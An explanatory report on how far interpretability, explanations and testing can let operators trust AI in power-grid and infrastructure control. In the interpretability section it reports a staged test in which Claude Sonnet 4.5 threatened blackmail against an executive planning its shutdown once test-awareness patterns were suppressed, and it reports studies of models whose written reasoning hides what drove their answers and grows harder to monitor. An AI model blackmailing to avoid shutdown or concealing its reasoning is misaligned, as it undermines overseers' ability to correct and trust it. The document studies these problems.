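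Rules chosen for their average performance admitted requests worth about 30 percent more in total, but they did worse than first come, first served on 7.5 percent of the request streams. Across the worst 5 percent of streams, they fell short by an average of 9.2 percent. They rejected low-value requests to leave room for more valuable ones, which never came on short streams. An engineer could have seen from the code that a rule reserved capacity for more valuable requests, but she would have needed data to know how often those requests would fail to arrive.

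The researchers then had the model write rules for a different goal. For each stream, they calculated:

difference = new rule's cost − old rule's cost

They scored each rule by averaging the worst 5 percent of these differences. Rules written to improve this score did worse than first come, first served on fewer than 0.01 percent of streams, but their average gain was only 12.3 percent. A rule designed by people never did worse in the tests and gained 6.2 percent.

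All of these rules were readable code, but changing the goal reduced average performance far more than copying networks into trees did. (The 30 percent figure is uncertain because it varied widely over five attempts.) Comparing a readable model with an opaque one can therefore be misleading if their designers were pursuing different goals.

### Measuring the cost for one task

An operator can use the same kind of comparison to find out what readability would cost it. It would run its best readable model and its best opaque one on the same days, convert their mistakes into money, and calculate for each day:

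difference = opaque model's cost − readable model's cost

Suppose the opaque model is $1,000 cheaper than the readable one on 95 days out of 100 and $10,000 more expensive on the other five. It saves $450 a day on average, and the operator has to decide whether that saving is worth the five bad days. The case for the opaque model would be much stronger if it were also cheaper on average across its worst 5 percent of days.

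This standard is demanding. Karimi and colleagues point out that if the existing rule is already perfect in 10 percent of cases, no replacement can beat it in those cases, so none can show an improvement across its worst 5 percent of cases. A useful opaque model could therefore fail the standard.

Performance on the worst days is also hard to measure. Karimi and colleagues used about 28,000 independent workloads for each task to reach 99 percent confidence in their conclusions. A grid company that gets one result a day would need almost 77 years to collect that many. Hourly results accumulate faster, but they aren't independent, because a forecast that is wrong at five o'clock is often still wrong at six. A year or two of records might show how much performance a readable model gives up on average, but for the worst days the company would probably need a simulator. Even then, the conclusion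 would hold only for conditions like the ones the company had simulated.

The readable model in the comparison should also be a strong one, such as a hand-built model, a decision tree copied from a neural network or a rule written by AI. Both sides should get the same data and a similar amount of effort. The operator should look at all the training runs on each side, not just the best one, and measure how long each model takes to run. Many of the AI-written rules that Karimi and colleagues tested for placing servers took longer than allowed on new problems, even though the researchers had rejected slow candidates during the search.

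The percentages from computing may not carry over to load forecasting, grid security or building control. Google could replay old workloads in a simulator to see what a different rule would have done. Replaying a day on a grid is harder, because a different control action would have changed the voltages and flows that followed.

The operator should check that its staff can understand the readable model. It could give engineers the model and some new situations, and ask them to predict the output without running it. Engineers could probably do this easily with Google's formula. With a thousand-leaf tree, an engineer could follow the path for any single situation but might be unable to list the situations in which the tree would disconnect a line.

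## Whether a large model can be fully understood

An operator that wants software to review written requests, as California's does, will probably end up using a large language model, because no short formula can read a paragraph of English. To understand the model, the operator depends on researchers who study how these models work internally. These researchers can now follow parts of the computation and even change it with predictable results. They are still far from full interpretability, which would let them predict what the model does with any input.

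### Finding a concept and changing it

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A concept rarely has its own number in this list. In the earlier example, the network had to add two units to recover the heat. Such a sum gives each number in the list a weight, and researchers call this set of weights a direction.

The simplest way to find a direction is to fit a linear probe. Researchers collect text that involves a concept and text that doesn't, such as outage requests that mention a fire and requests that don't. They then look for the weights that best separate the two. Researchers can only use a probe to find a concept that somebody has already thought of.

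A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

activations ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + … (with nearly all strengths at zero)

Researchers then read the passages where a direction is strong and give the direction a label, such as "Texas". Directions found this way are called features. A circuit is a group of features or neurons, and the connections between them, that does one job.

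A feature could track a concept without affecting what the model does, so researchers also change the feature and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered Austin. In their trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered Sacramento.

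This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. The trace also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step account is correct but incomplete.

The trace comes from a substitute model. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains that researchers replace parts of the original model with a more readable component trained to approximate them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, this component had 30 million features. It doesn't copy the original perfectly, and the researchers fill each gap with an "error node" that they can't interpret. They also use the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another, without explaining them. They can therefore see that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model moved it there.

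### How much of a large model these methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that figure is hard to pin down, and that even their successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When a trace succeeded, they usually understood the overall picture in one or two hours, before any follow-up experiments. At that rate, tracing one output for each of the 500 requests that California's agents review in a night would take 500 to 1,000 hours. Analysts need about 40 hours to review a whole day's requests.

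A trace that finds no fault is also only weak evidence that the model has none. Suppose 10 percent of models have a certain hidden fault, and a trace would reveal it a quarter of the time. If the trace finds nothing, the chance that the model has the fault falls only to 7.7 percent (0.075 / 0.975). These numbers are invented, but Lindsey and colleagues think their own method would quite probably miss computations that matter for safety.

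Sparse autoencoders have had a mixed record too. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) tested whether they helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from those in training. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also need much less compute, and the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match them at tasks such as spotting poor-quality data.

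Neither result rules out a complete account, because a probe is trained to find something chosen in advance. A more serious problem is that the dictionary may not be the right one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, broke a feature for "Einstein" down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They suggest choosing the size of the dictionary to suit the task. If the list of parts depends on the size a researcher picks, it isn't clear what explaining all of the parts would mean.

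Researchers also can't normally check whether a dictionary is correct, because nobody knows which features a real model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and they recovered 9 percent of those features. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations.

A newer method avoids dictionaries. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, looks for activity that makes a model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later on. It uses a Jacobian, a table of slopes like the one in a power-flow program. Here the slopes measure how much a small change in a middle layer alters the model's final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is:

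word scores = W × J × activations

*J* is the table of slopes, and *W* is the model's own table for turning its final layer into words. The result is a ranked list of words that the model may never write.

In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the list although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, so several computations were using the same pattern.

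But the patterns cover little of the model's activity. Typically about 25 were active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in the activations. When the researchers suppressed the strongest ones, multi-step reasoning nearly failed, but the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. In another test, they gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Someone who monitored only these patterns would miss whatever the model does without them.

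The list doesn't show how its words are related, either. Suppose an outage agent's list contained "line", "overload" and "approve". The list would look the same whether the agent was treating approval as the cause of an overload or as a way to prevent one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges this limit and reports that some lists make no sense to the researchers.

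### Training a network to be easier to read

Developers can train a model to be less tangled from the start, instead of untangling a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

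They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had only nine connections. One neuron detected an opening mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and a later layer copied that information to the end of the text.

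A second circuit decided whether a list should close with one square bracket or two. It detected opening brackets, averaged that signal over all the text so far, and chose two brackets if the average was high enough. The researchers saw that this method should fail on long lists because the extra text lowers the average. Two opening brackets average 0.2 among 10 symbols, but only 0.02 among 100. When they tested long lists, the complete network made the mistake they expected, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability.

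An operator would want this kind of understanding, because it exposed a failure before anyone had come across it. But each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time, and the researchers had picked three that looked simple. The account also covers only one task. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit used nine of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit had 283 connections, and other parts that the researchers left out of their description had 1,217 more.

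A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of whole circuits. It found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the surviving weights, far more than in ordinary networks.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a readable frontier model. They have begun to connect sparse models to ordinary ones, so that a change to the sparse model carries over to the ordinary one. In early tests, this worked for the choice of quotation mark and less strongly for the choice between a colon and a new line.

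### What the hardness results rule out

Some of what researchers want to know may be out of reach for any method. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how the work of finding circuits grows with the size of a network. It analyses plain layered networks, which are also a component of language models. A typical problem is to find a set of at most, say, 20 neurons that on their own produce the same output as the whole network for one input.

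A network of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of neurons, or about 10³⁰. A clever method might not have to try them all, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can do this quickly for every network. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be nearly as small as the smallest.

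The problem is even harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. An operator would care most about this version, since a circuit that matches a controller on ordinary days might not match it in a storm.

These are worst-case results, however, so they leave open whether the networks people actually train are easier. Scheduling generators also involves an enormous number of possibilities, yet software regularly finds very good schedules. Trained networks might similarly have a structure that makes their circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that don't behave like the full model.

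A less ambitious problem, finding a circuit that may include unnecessary neurons, can be easy. An engineer can delete neurons one at a time until the output for one input changes. The neurons left just before the change form a circuit that is enough to produce the output, and the last neuron she deleted is one that circuit needs. With 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 trials. The circuit may contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing, so it is a poor explanation, but she learns from it where an intervention would have an effect.

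She could also name ten neurons and check whether the output stays the same whichever combination of them is removed. There are only 1,024 combinations, so a computer can try them all even if the network is large. None of these results prevents her from proving that a network's output stays within some range, which may not require finding a circuit.

### Whether partial understanding is enough

Researchers who want a complete account worry most about faults that nobody has thought of. Lindsey and colleagues argue that guessing a mechanism is often harder than testing the guess, and will get harder as models improve. They therefore want tools that make few assumptions. They found, for example, that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chose a rhyming word before starting the line, although they had expected it to improvise. In an infrastructure controller, a mechanism that surprised its developers could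 be a serious fault.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why his team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now prefers problems connected to a concrete safety goal, where researchers can measure whether a method helps. One reason he gives is Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model can tell it is being tested, where strengthening or weakening a direction in the model's activations worked better than more complicated methods.

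Anthropic later showed that a partial account of a model can be useful. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down, but it never did. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in its word lists before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, which showed that its good behaviour in this test depended partly on signs that the test was staged.

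The disagreement depends largely on whether people can name the dangerous faults in advance. An operator can name many of them for an outage agent. The operator might want to know whether the agent considers a fire near the line, or responds differently when a large company makes the request. Researchers could look for a direction that represents each of these factors, change it, and see whether the recommendation changes. This would be worth doing even if it answered only a few questions.

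Partial understanding helps much less with faults that nobody has named. Complete understanding would help more, and Amodei is betting that researchers can get close enough to it in time. But Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". An operator choosing a system now can't count on researchers reaching that level of understanding, and will need some other protection against unknown faults.

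### Small controllers are a different problem

Many infrastructure controllers are tiny compared with a language model. The supercomputer scheduler that Li and colleagues copied into a tree had 801 adjustable numbers. At the smallest sizes, a complete account can fit on one line. Suppose a voltage controller has a single input, the voltage error *e*, and four units:

power absorbed = 1.5 × max(0, e) − 1.5 × max(0, −e) + 3 × max(0, e − 0.04) − 3 × max(0, −e − 0.04)

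Each "max" is one unit, which outputs zero until its input becomes positive. An engineer can work out everything this network will do. For errors of up to 0.04 in either direction, it outputs 1.5 times the error. Beyond that, it adds 4.5 for each further unit of error.

This approach soon becomes unwieldy. Every network built from such units divides its possible inputs into regions and applies a straight-line rule in each. A network of these units with the same three inputs and layer sizes as the scheduler could have up to about 356 million regions. It would probably have far fewer, and software could list them all, but even a list of 10,000 rules would be too long for a person to follow.

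If a network has three inputs, an engineer could run it on every combination of 100 values of each and tabulate all million results. She might miss a narrow spike in the output between two tested values, though for a network of this kind she can calculate how steep a spike could be. With 100 sensors, even two values of each would give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. So the number of inputs can matter more than the number of weights, and a small network that reads a whole region's sensors may still be hard to analyse completely.

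Sparse training might help here. Even if it multiplied the computing needed for an 801-number network by 1,000, the network would still need far less than a language model. But Gao and colleagues tested their method on Python code, and a controller's computation might not divide into such neat circuits.

Even a complete account of the controller isn't enough to predict what the equipment will do, as with the one-line voltage rule. Suppose the engineer connects the four-unit controller to the line from the earlier example, with a reactance of 0.5 and the same delay before the response takes effect. An initial error of 0.045 becomes −0.041, then 0.033, and dies away, but a slightly larger error of 0.05 becomes −0.053, then 0.058, −0.071 and 0.099, and keeps growing.

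The boundary between the two cases is an error of 0.048. That number appears nowhere in the controller because it also depends on the line. If the line's reactance rises to 0.6, the boundary falls to about 0.042. The engineer can calculate the boundary for one line and one controller, but a real grid has many of both, and they affect one another.

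## Whether explanations help control-room staff catch bad decisions

Vendors can add explanations to a model that nobody fully understands. The most useful explanations would help control-room staff notice when the model is wrong, but the common kinds only describe how an output depended on the inputs.

### What a split forecast shows

Suppose a neural network forecasts a load of 520 megawatts for this evening, against an average of 450. SHAP, one of a family called feature attribution methods, might split the difference like this:

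520 = 450 + 50 (temperature) + 30 (hour) − 10 (holiday)

An engineer can see that the temperature reading raised the forecast most and that the holiday lowered it slightly. If the thermometer is stuck at 38 degrees and it is raining outside, she has good reason to distrust the +50 that the reading added to the forecast.

The split shows how the network reached its forecast, not what drives demand in the town. If demand rose on past hot days because tourists came, a hot day without tourists would still get the same +50. The split also doesn't show whether the forecast is right. The contributions will add up to the forecast of 520 even if the load turns out to be 600. A factory that opened last week won't appear in the split if the network has no input for it.

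Different methods can also divide the same forecast differently without any of them being wrong. Suppose high temperature alone would add 20 megawatts and the evening hour alone would add nothing, but together they add 80, because people come home and switch on their air conditioning. SHAP averages each input's effect over the possible orders of adding the inputs. Temperature adds 20 if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, which averages 50, and the hour adds 0 or 60, which averages 30. Another method removes one input at a time and measures how far the forecast falls. It attributes 80 to temperature and 60 to the hour, or 140 in total, although the two inputs raised the forecast by only 80.

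*GRANITE* (2026) describes such interactions as one of two main sources of disagreement. The other is correlation between inputs. If a network uses the hour but not the temperature, some versions of SHAP give temperature no credit, while others give it some because temperature helps predict the hour.

In practice, explanation methods disagree substantially. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlations between methods were below 0.5. (A correlation of 1 means two methods rank the inputs in the same order of importance, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.) Much of this disagreement is unsurprising, because the methods calculate different quantities. It is more worrying if one method gives a different order each time an engineer runs it with the same settings.

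The explanation can also depend on which type of model the operator installed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions but disagree about which inputs matter, and attributes much of that disagreement to differences in model type. It also cites evidence that the contributions SHAP assigns to inputs are volatile when researchers retrain the same type of model from a different random start. ERCOT's daily retraining could therefore change the explanations as well as the forecasts.

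### The benefits that ERCOT expects

ERCOT's forecast for large flexible loads would be a good place to test explanations, since its error rises so much in the early evening. Two ERCOT employees, Tirupati and Fu (2025), used it as their case study in *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML*. They suggest that explanations could show how customers with these loads respond to weather, time of day, day of the week, prices and grid stress. They expect explanations to lead to more accurate forecasts, a more reliable grid, more customers willing to reduce their load and a more efficient market.

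The presentation gives no measurements for any of these claims. It lists the forecast as in operation but describes only what explanations "can" do.

Explanations could plausibly improve forecasts, because Rudin's team in New York improved its predictions by reading models and fixing the data. But that helps engineers who rebuild a model over several weeks, while staff on the evening shift need to know whether to believe that night's forecast. ERCOT could test whether explanations help these staff by showing explanations to half of its shifts, recording every adjustment that staff make to the forecast, and checking which adjustments reduced the error.

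*Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes detectors that found 40 of 41 attacks in records from a test water plant. Researchers at the University of Bristol added explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, to help plant staff understand the alerts. The article quotes experts who expect these explanations to improve decisions, but it reports no trial with plant staff.

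### Agreeing more without catching more

A trial would have to count good and bad recommendations separately. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Without explanations, staff reject 20 of the wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones, so 87.5 percent of their decisions are correct. With explanations, they reject only 10 wrong ones and 19 right ones. Their accuracy rises to 94.1 percent, even though they catch half as many bad recommendations. If accepting a wrong recommendation does 100 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the explanations have made the operator worse off.

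Earlier laboratory research didn't settle whether this happens. In a meta-analysis of ten studies, Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that making automation more transparent improves people's performance on average. A larger meta-analysis of 89 experiments by Sargent and colleagues, cited in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, found that transparency reduced errors and increased speed, but may also have made people rely too much on the automation when it was wrong. Transparency in this research can mean any information about what a machine is doing, so the results cover more than explanations.

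In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people to audit 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The AI system was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. One group saw only the system's verdicts, another also had a dashboard with SHAP and similar explanation tools, and a third could question a language model that used the same tools.

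| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy. But someone who agreed with all 20 of the AI's verdicts would have scored 70 percent, so most of the improvement could have come from agreeing more often. Participants who had language-model explanations almost always gave up a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. Participants had experience with AI, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't require experience with drone security, and professionals might keep their correct answers more often.

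*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports less benefit. People who saw only a prediction were fairly good at telling when to follow it, and relied on right predictions more than on wrong ones. Adding explanations written by a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and average accuracy didn't improve.

Whether explanations help seems to depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), language-model explanations gave the best results on verbal logic problems. On visual problems, most of the gain came from the AI's prediction, and no form of additional support was significantly better than another. This is probably because a reader can check each step of a logical argument against the problem, while she may only be able to check a sentence about a picture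 by looking again at the picture she already found difficult.

That would also explain why the stuck thermometer is a favourable case. The engineer can compare the +50 with the weather outside, which doesn't depend on the network. Explanations help most when staff have enough time to check them against something independent. If the explanation were only that "recent patterns" had raised the forecast, she would have nothing to check and might just feel more confident.

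### What air traffic controllers noticed

Air traffic controllers can check an explanation against the aircraft they see on radar and their own knowledge of how they would handle them. For *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to comment aloud while two AI agents managed simulated traffic. The displays marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to a decision. One agent, Falcon, also displayed its plans.

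The simpler agent, Hawk, treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers disagreed because the speed difference was only 12 knots, so a gap of 10 nautical miles would take 25 minutes to shrink to the required five. The display had shown them why Hawk was being too cautious, and they could check that reason against the speeds.

They also caught a mistake that the display didn't explain. They couldn't understand why Hawk kept giving directions to an aircraft that they thought should have returned to its own navigation. They recognised the decision as poor by comparing it with what a competent controller would have done.

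Falcon's plans gave the controllers more information but were harder to interpret. Seeing how the agents worked didn't guarantee trust, and the controllers became more negative when an agent repeated a mistake. These are preliminary findings from people watching a simulation. The study shows how an explanation can expose a mistake, but not how often it would, because Procter and colleagues don't report how many controllers took part or compare them with a group that had no explanations.

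Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, compared two ways of showing an algorithm's proposals for keeping aircraft apart to 11 experienced controllers and 10 students in Toulouse. In one condition, participants saw only the proposed routes. In the other, they also saw a heatmap of alternatives, with safe changes of course in green and unsafe ones in red. If the algorithm proposed turning an aircraft right, a controller could use the heatmap to check whether it could safely turn left.

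The heatmap reduced mental workload, as measured from brain activity, and made participants more willing to use the tool. It did not significantly change how much they thought the tool would improve their work. In interviews, the experienced controllers preferred the plain display and worried that the heatmap would hide important information. The researchers do not report how many bad proposals each group caught, so the heatmap might have made the work feel easier without making it safer.

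### Trust without reading anyone's mind

Controllers already depend on colleagues whose thoughts they can't inspect. For an ethnography in *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed two British operations rooms and talked with 12 controllers. When an aircraft crosses from one sector to another, the two controllers agree on its heading and height, and the receiving controller can then see whether it arrives as agreed. Over many shifts, colleagues learn how far they can rely on one another.

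Controllers learn from experience where their tools go wrong. One said that in some situations at least half of the conflicts a warning tool displayed were never real, so controllers had to get good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another thought a tool was right about 90 percent of the time and knew where it had been misleading before. Controllers share this knowledge with colleagues, and the work stays safe even though the tools are unreliable in some situations.

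This suggests that staff need to know where an AI system fails, as with ERCOT's early-evening forecasts, more than they need an explanation of each output. Procter and Rouncefield still want explanations, because these could help controllers link an agent's behaviour to the circumstances in which it occurs.

Experience helps less with rare failures. A controller who sees a tool fail every week soon learns the pattern, but nobody on the shift may ever have seen a failure that happens once in ten years. The knowledge also goes out of date when a vendor replaces the model, because an update can change an agent's weaknesses overnight, while an experienced colleague changes slowly.

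### When a language model explains itself

A language-model agent can write its own explanation, which is easy to read but may not describe what the model did. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. But inside the model, one path had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit.

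*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether it appeared in the written reasoning. It did in 25 percent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek's R1. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the length of an explanation does not indicate whether it is honest.

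An outage agent could have the same fault. Suppose a request includes the words "approved last year", and the agent recommends approval in three paragraphs about line loadings. A reviewer can't tell from those paragraphs whether the old approval determined the recommendation. An engineer could test this by running the request several times with those words and several times without them, because the agent's answers vary. If the recommendation usually changes when the words are removed, the written reasons left out something important.

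More capable models may not make this easier. In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. An operator that supervises an agent by reading its reasoning would therefore need to repeat such tests whenever it changes the model.

Written reasoning can still be useful if it leads staff to evidence, such as a power-flow study that an engineer can repeat. She can then check whether an outage is safe without knowing whether the study influenced the agent's decision.

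### Time pressure and lost practice

Checking an AI's decision leaves staff less time to correct it. If they have five minutes to deal with an overloaded line, and take one minute to read the explanation and three to run the simulation, they have one minute left to choose another remedy. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review covering 20 papers on explanations, reports that in some of this research, showing several types of explanation at once increased people's mental load. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, but it also links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that people find very reassuring.

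Designers can keep most of an explanation's detail out of routine work. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display that lets controllers replay an agent's decisions step by step. The display is meant for training and review, because that much detail would burden controllers during routine work. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* finds that explanations work better when something triggers them, such as low confidence or a high-risk action, than when they appear constantly. The confidence trigger depends on the system detecting when its decisions are doubtful, so it would miss mistakes made with high confidence.

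AI advice may be of little use to operators in a severe emergency. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mostly engineering students, deal with faults in a simulated chemical plant. An AI system that identified the fault and listed the steps to recover made people faster at handling two simpler faults, but it did not significantly improve the outcome when a reactor was overheating and alarms flooded the screen. Filtering out the less important alarms reduced errors in that scenario, although the researchers made so many comparisons that this could be chance. The experiment tested advice rather than explanations, but people who can't use the advice are unlikely to have time for the reasons behind it.

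Staff also need enough skill to recognise a bad recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 percent.

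AI could gradually remove that experience. If an engineer used to work out 200 remedies a year and an AI system now proposes all but ten, she gets a twentieth of the practice, and a new colleague may never develop her judgement. The controllers in Toulouse worried about losing skills, and some, especially students, began to doubt their own solutions when the algorithm proposed something else. None of these experiments ran long enough to measure any loss of skill. An operator may be legally required to keep a person in charge, but that person will be a weak safeguard if she has forgotten how to do the work.

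Nguyen and colleagues suggest making people check a claim against the data before they can confirm an action. An operator could also have staff record their own answer first, or withhold the AI's advice in some cases. If California's grid operator withheld it for one in 20 of the 500 requests that its agents review each night, analysts would assess 25 by themselves, which would take roughly an hour and a half at their usual pace of about three and a half minutes per request. This would keep them in practice, and comparing their answers with the agents' would help show how often the agents miss a problem.

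## How much testing an unexplained system needs

If staff can't be relied on to catch bad decisions, an operator might rely on the system's track record instead. Defenders of tested black boxes think a good enough record can replace an explanation. But the rarer a failure is, the longer the operator has to wait to learn how often it happens.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller has the same small chance *p* of failing in every hour, and that each hour is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through *n* hours without a failure is:

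(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

A controller that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has a 37 percent chance of getting through a 1,000-hour trial, so a clean trial of that length isn't very convincing. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time. Since e^(−np) is 0.05 when *np* is about 3, that rate is:

95 percent upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

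This is the rule of three. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but no one can establish that from the record alone.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | At one site | At 100 comparable sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 125 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

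A single failure during the trial raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The operator would then need about 474,000 hours of testing in total, instead of 300,000, to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

### The limits of testing very reliable software

The last row of the table comes from aviation, where one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is a common requirement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how anyone could know that software meets it. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for *t₀* hours without failing, they derive:

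chance of another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and only a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000. It would have to run for a billion hours without a failure before an observer could give it a 50 percent chance of lasting another billion.

An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier reasons. In one of their examples, someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants even odds that it will run for a million without failing must have believed roughly that before testing began. Engineers can have that kind of prior confidence in a protective relay, because its rule is short and they have used similar relays for decades. They have much less basis for confidence in a neural network whose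 rule nobody can follow, so the lack of an explanation matters most when the failures of concern are rare.

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about ordinary software, which programmers could read, and they still concluded that nobody could demonstrate very high reliability in a complex program. An operator that replaced its black box with thousands of lines of readable code would have much the same problem.

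Finding and fixing faults also gets slower as testing goes on, because the faults that cause failures most often show up first. In one set of test data, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A study of some large systems found that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examines the shortcut of running three separately written programs and letting the majority decide. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two programs will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. If the programmers tend to make the same mistakes, the true figure might be once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would have only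 about an 8 percent chance of producing even one joint failure. In an experiment the paper cites, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

Systems that act less often can need far less testing. Butler and Finelli's usual target is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. By their arithmetic, a program that acts ten times a second would need more than a million years of testing, but one that acts once a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test, would need about 16 months. A tool that plans the grid a day ahead might come close to this, although somebody would still have to supply realistic cases and check every answer. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful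 case, but probably not in all.

### How infrastructure breaks the assumptions

In the table, using 100 sites shortens the test to 125 days, but those days may not cover all the conditions the system will face. If they run from October to early February, the 300,000 hours may not include any heatwave. The sites also run the same software, so they could all fail at once. For that kind of failure, the 100 sites provide only one record of 3,000 hours. The operator could rule out only joint failure rates above 1 in 1,000 hours, or almost nine a year.

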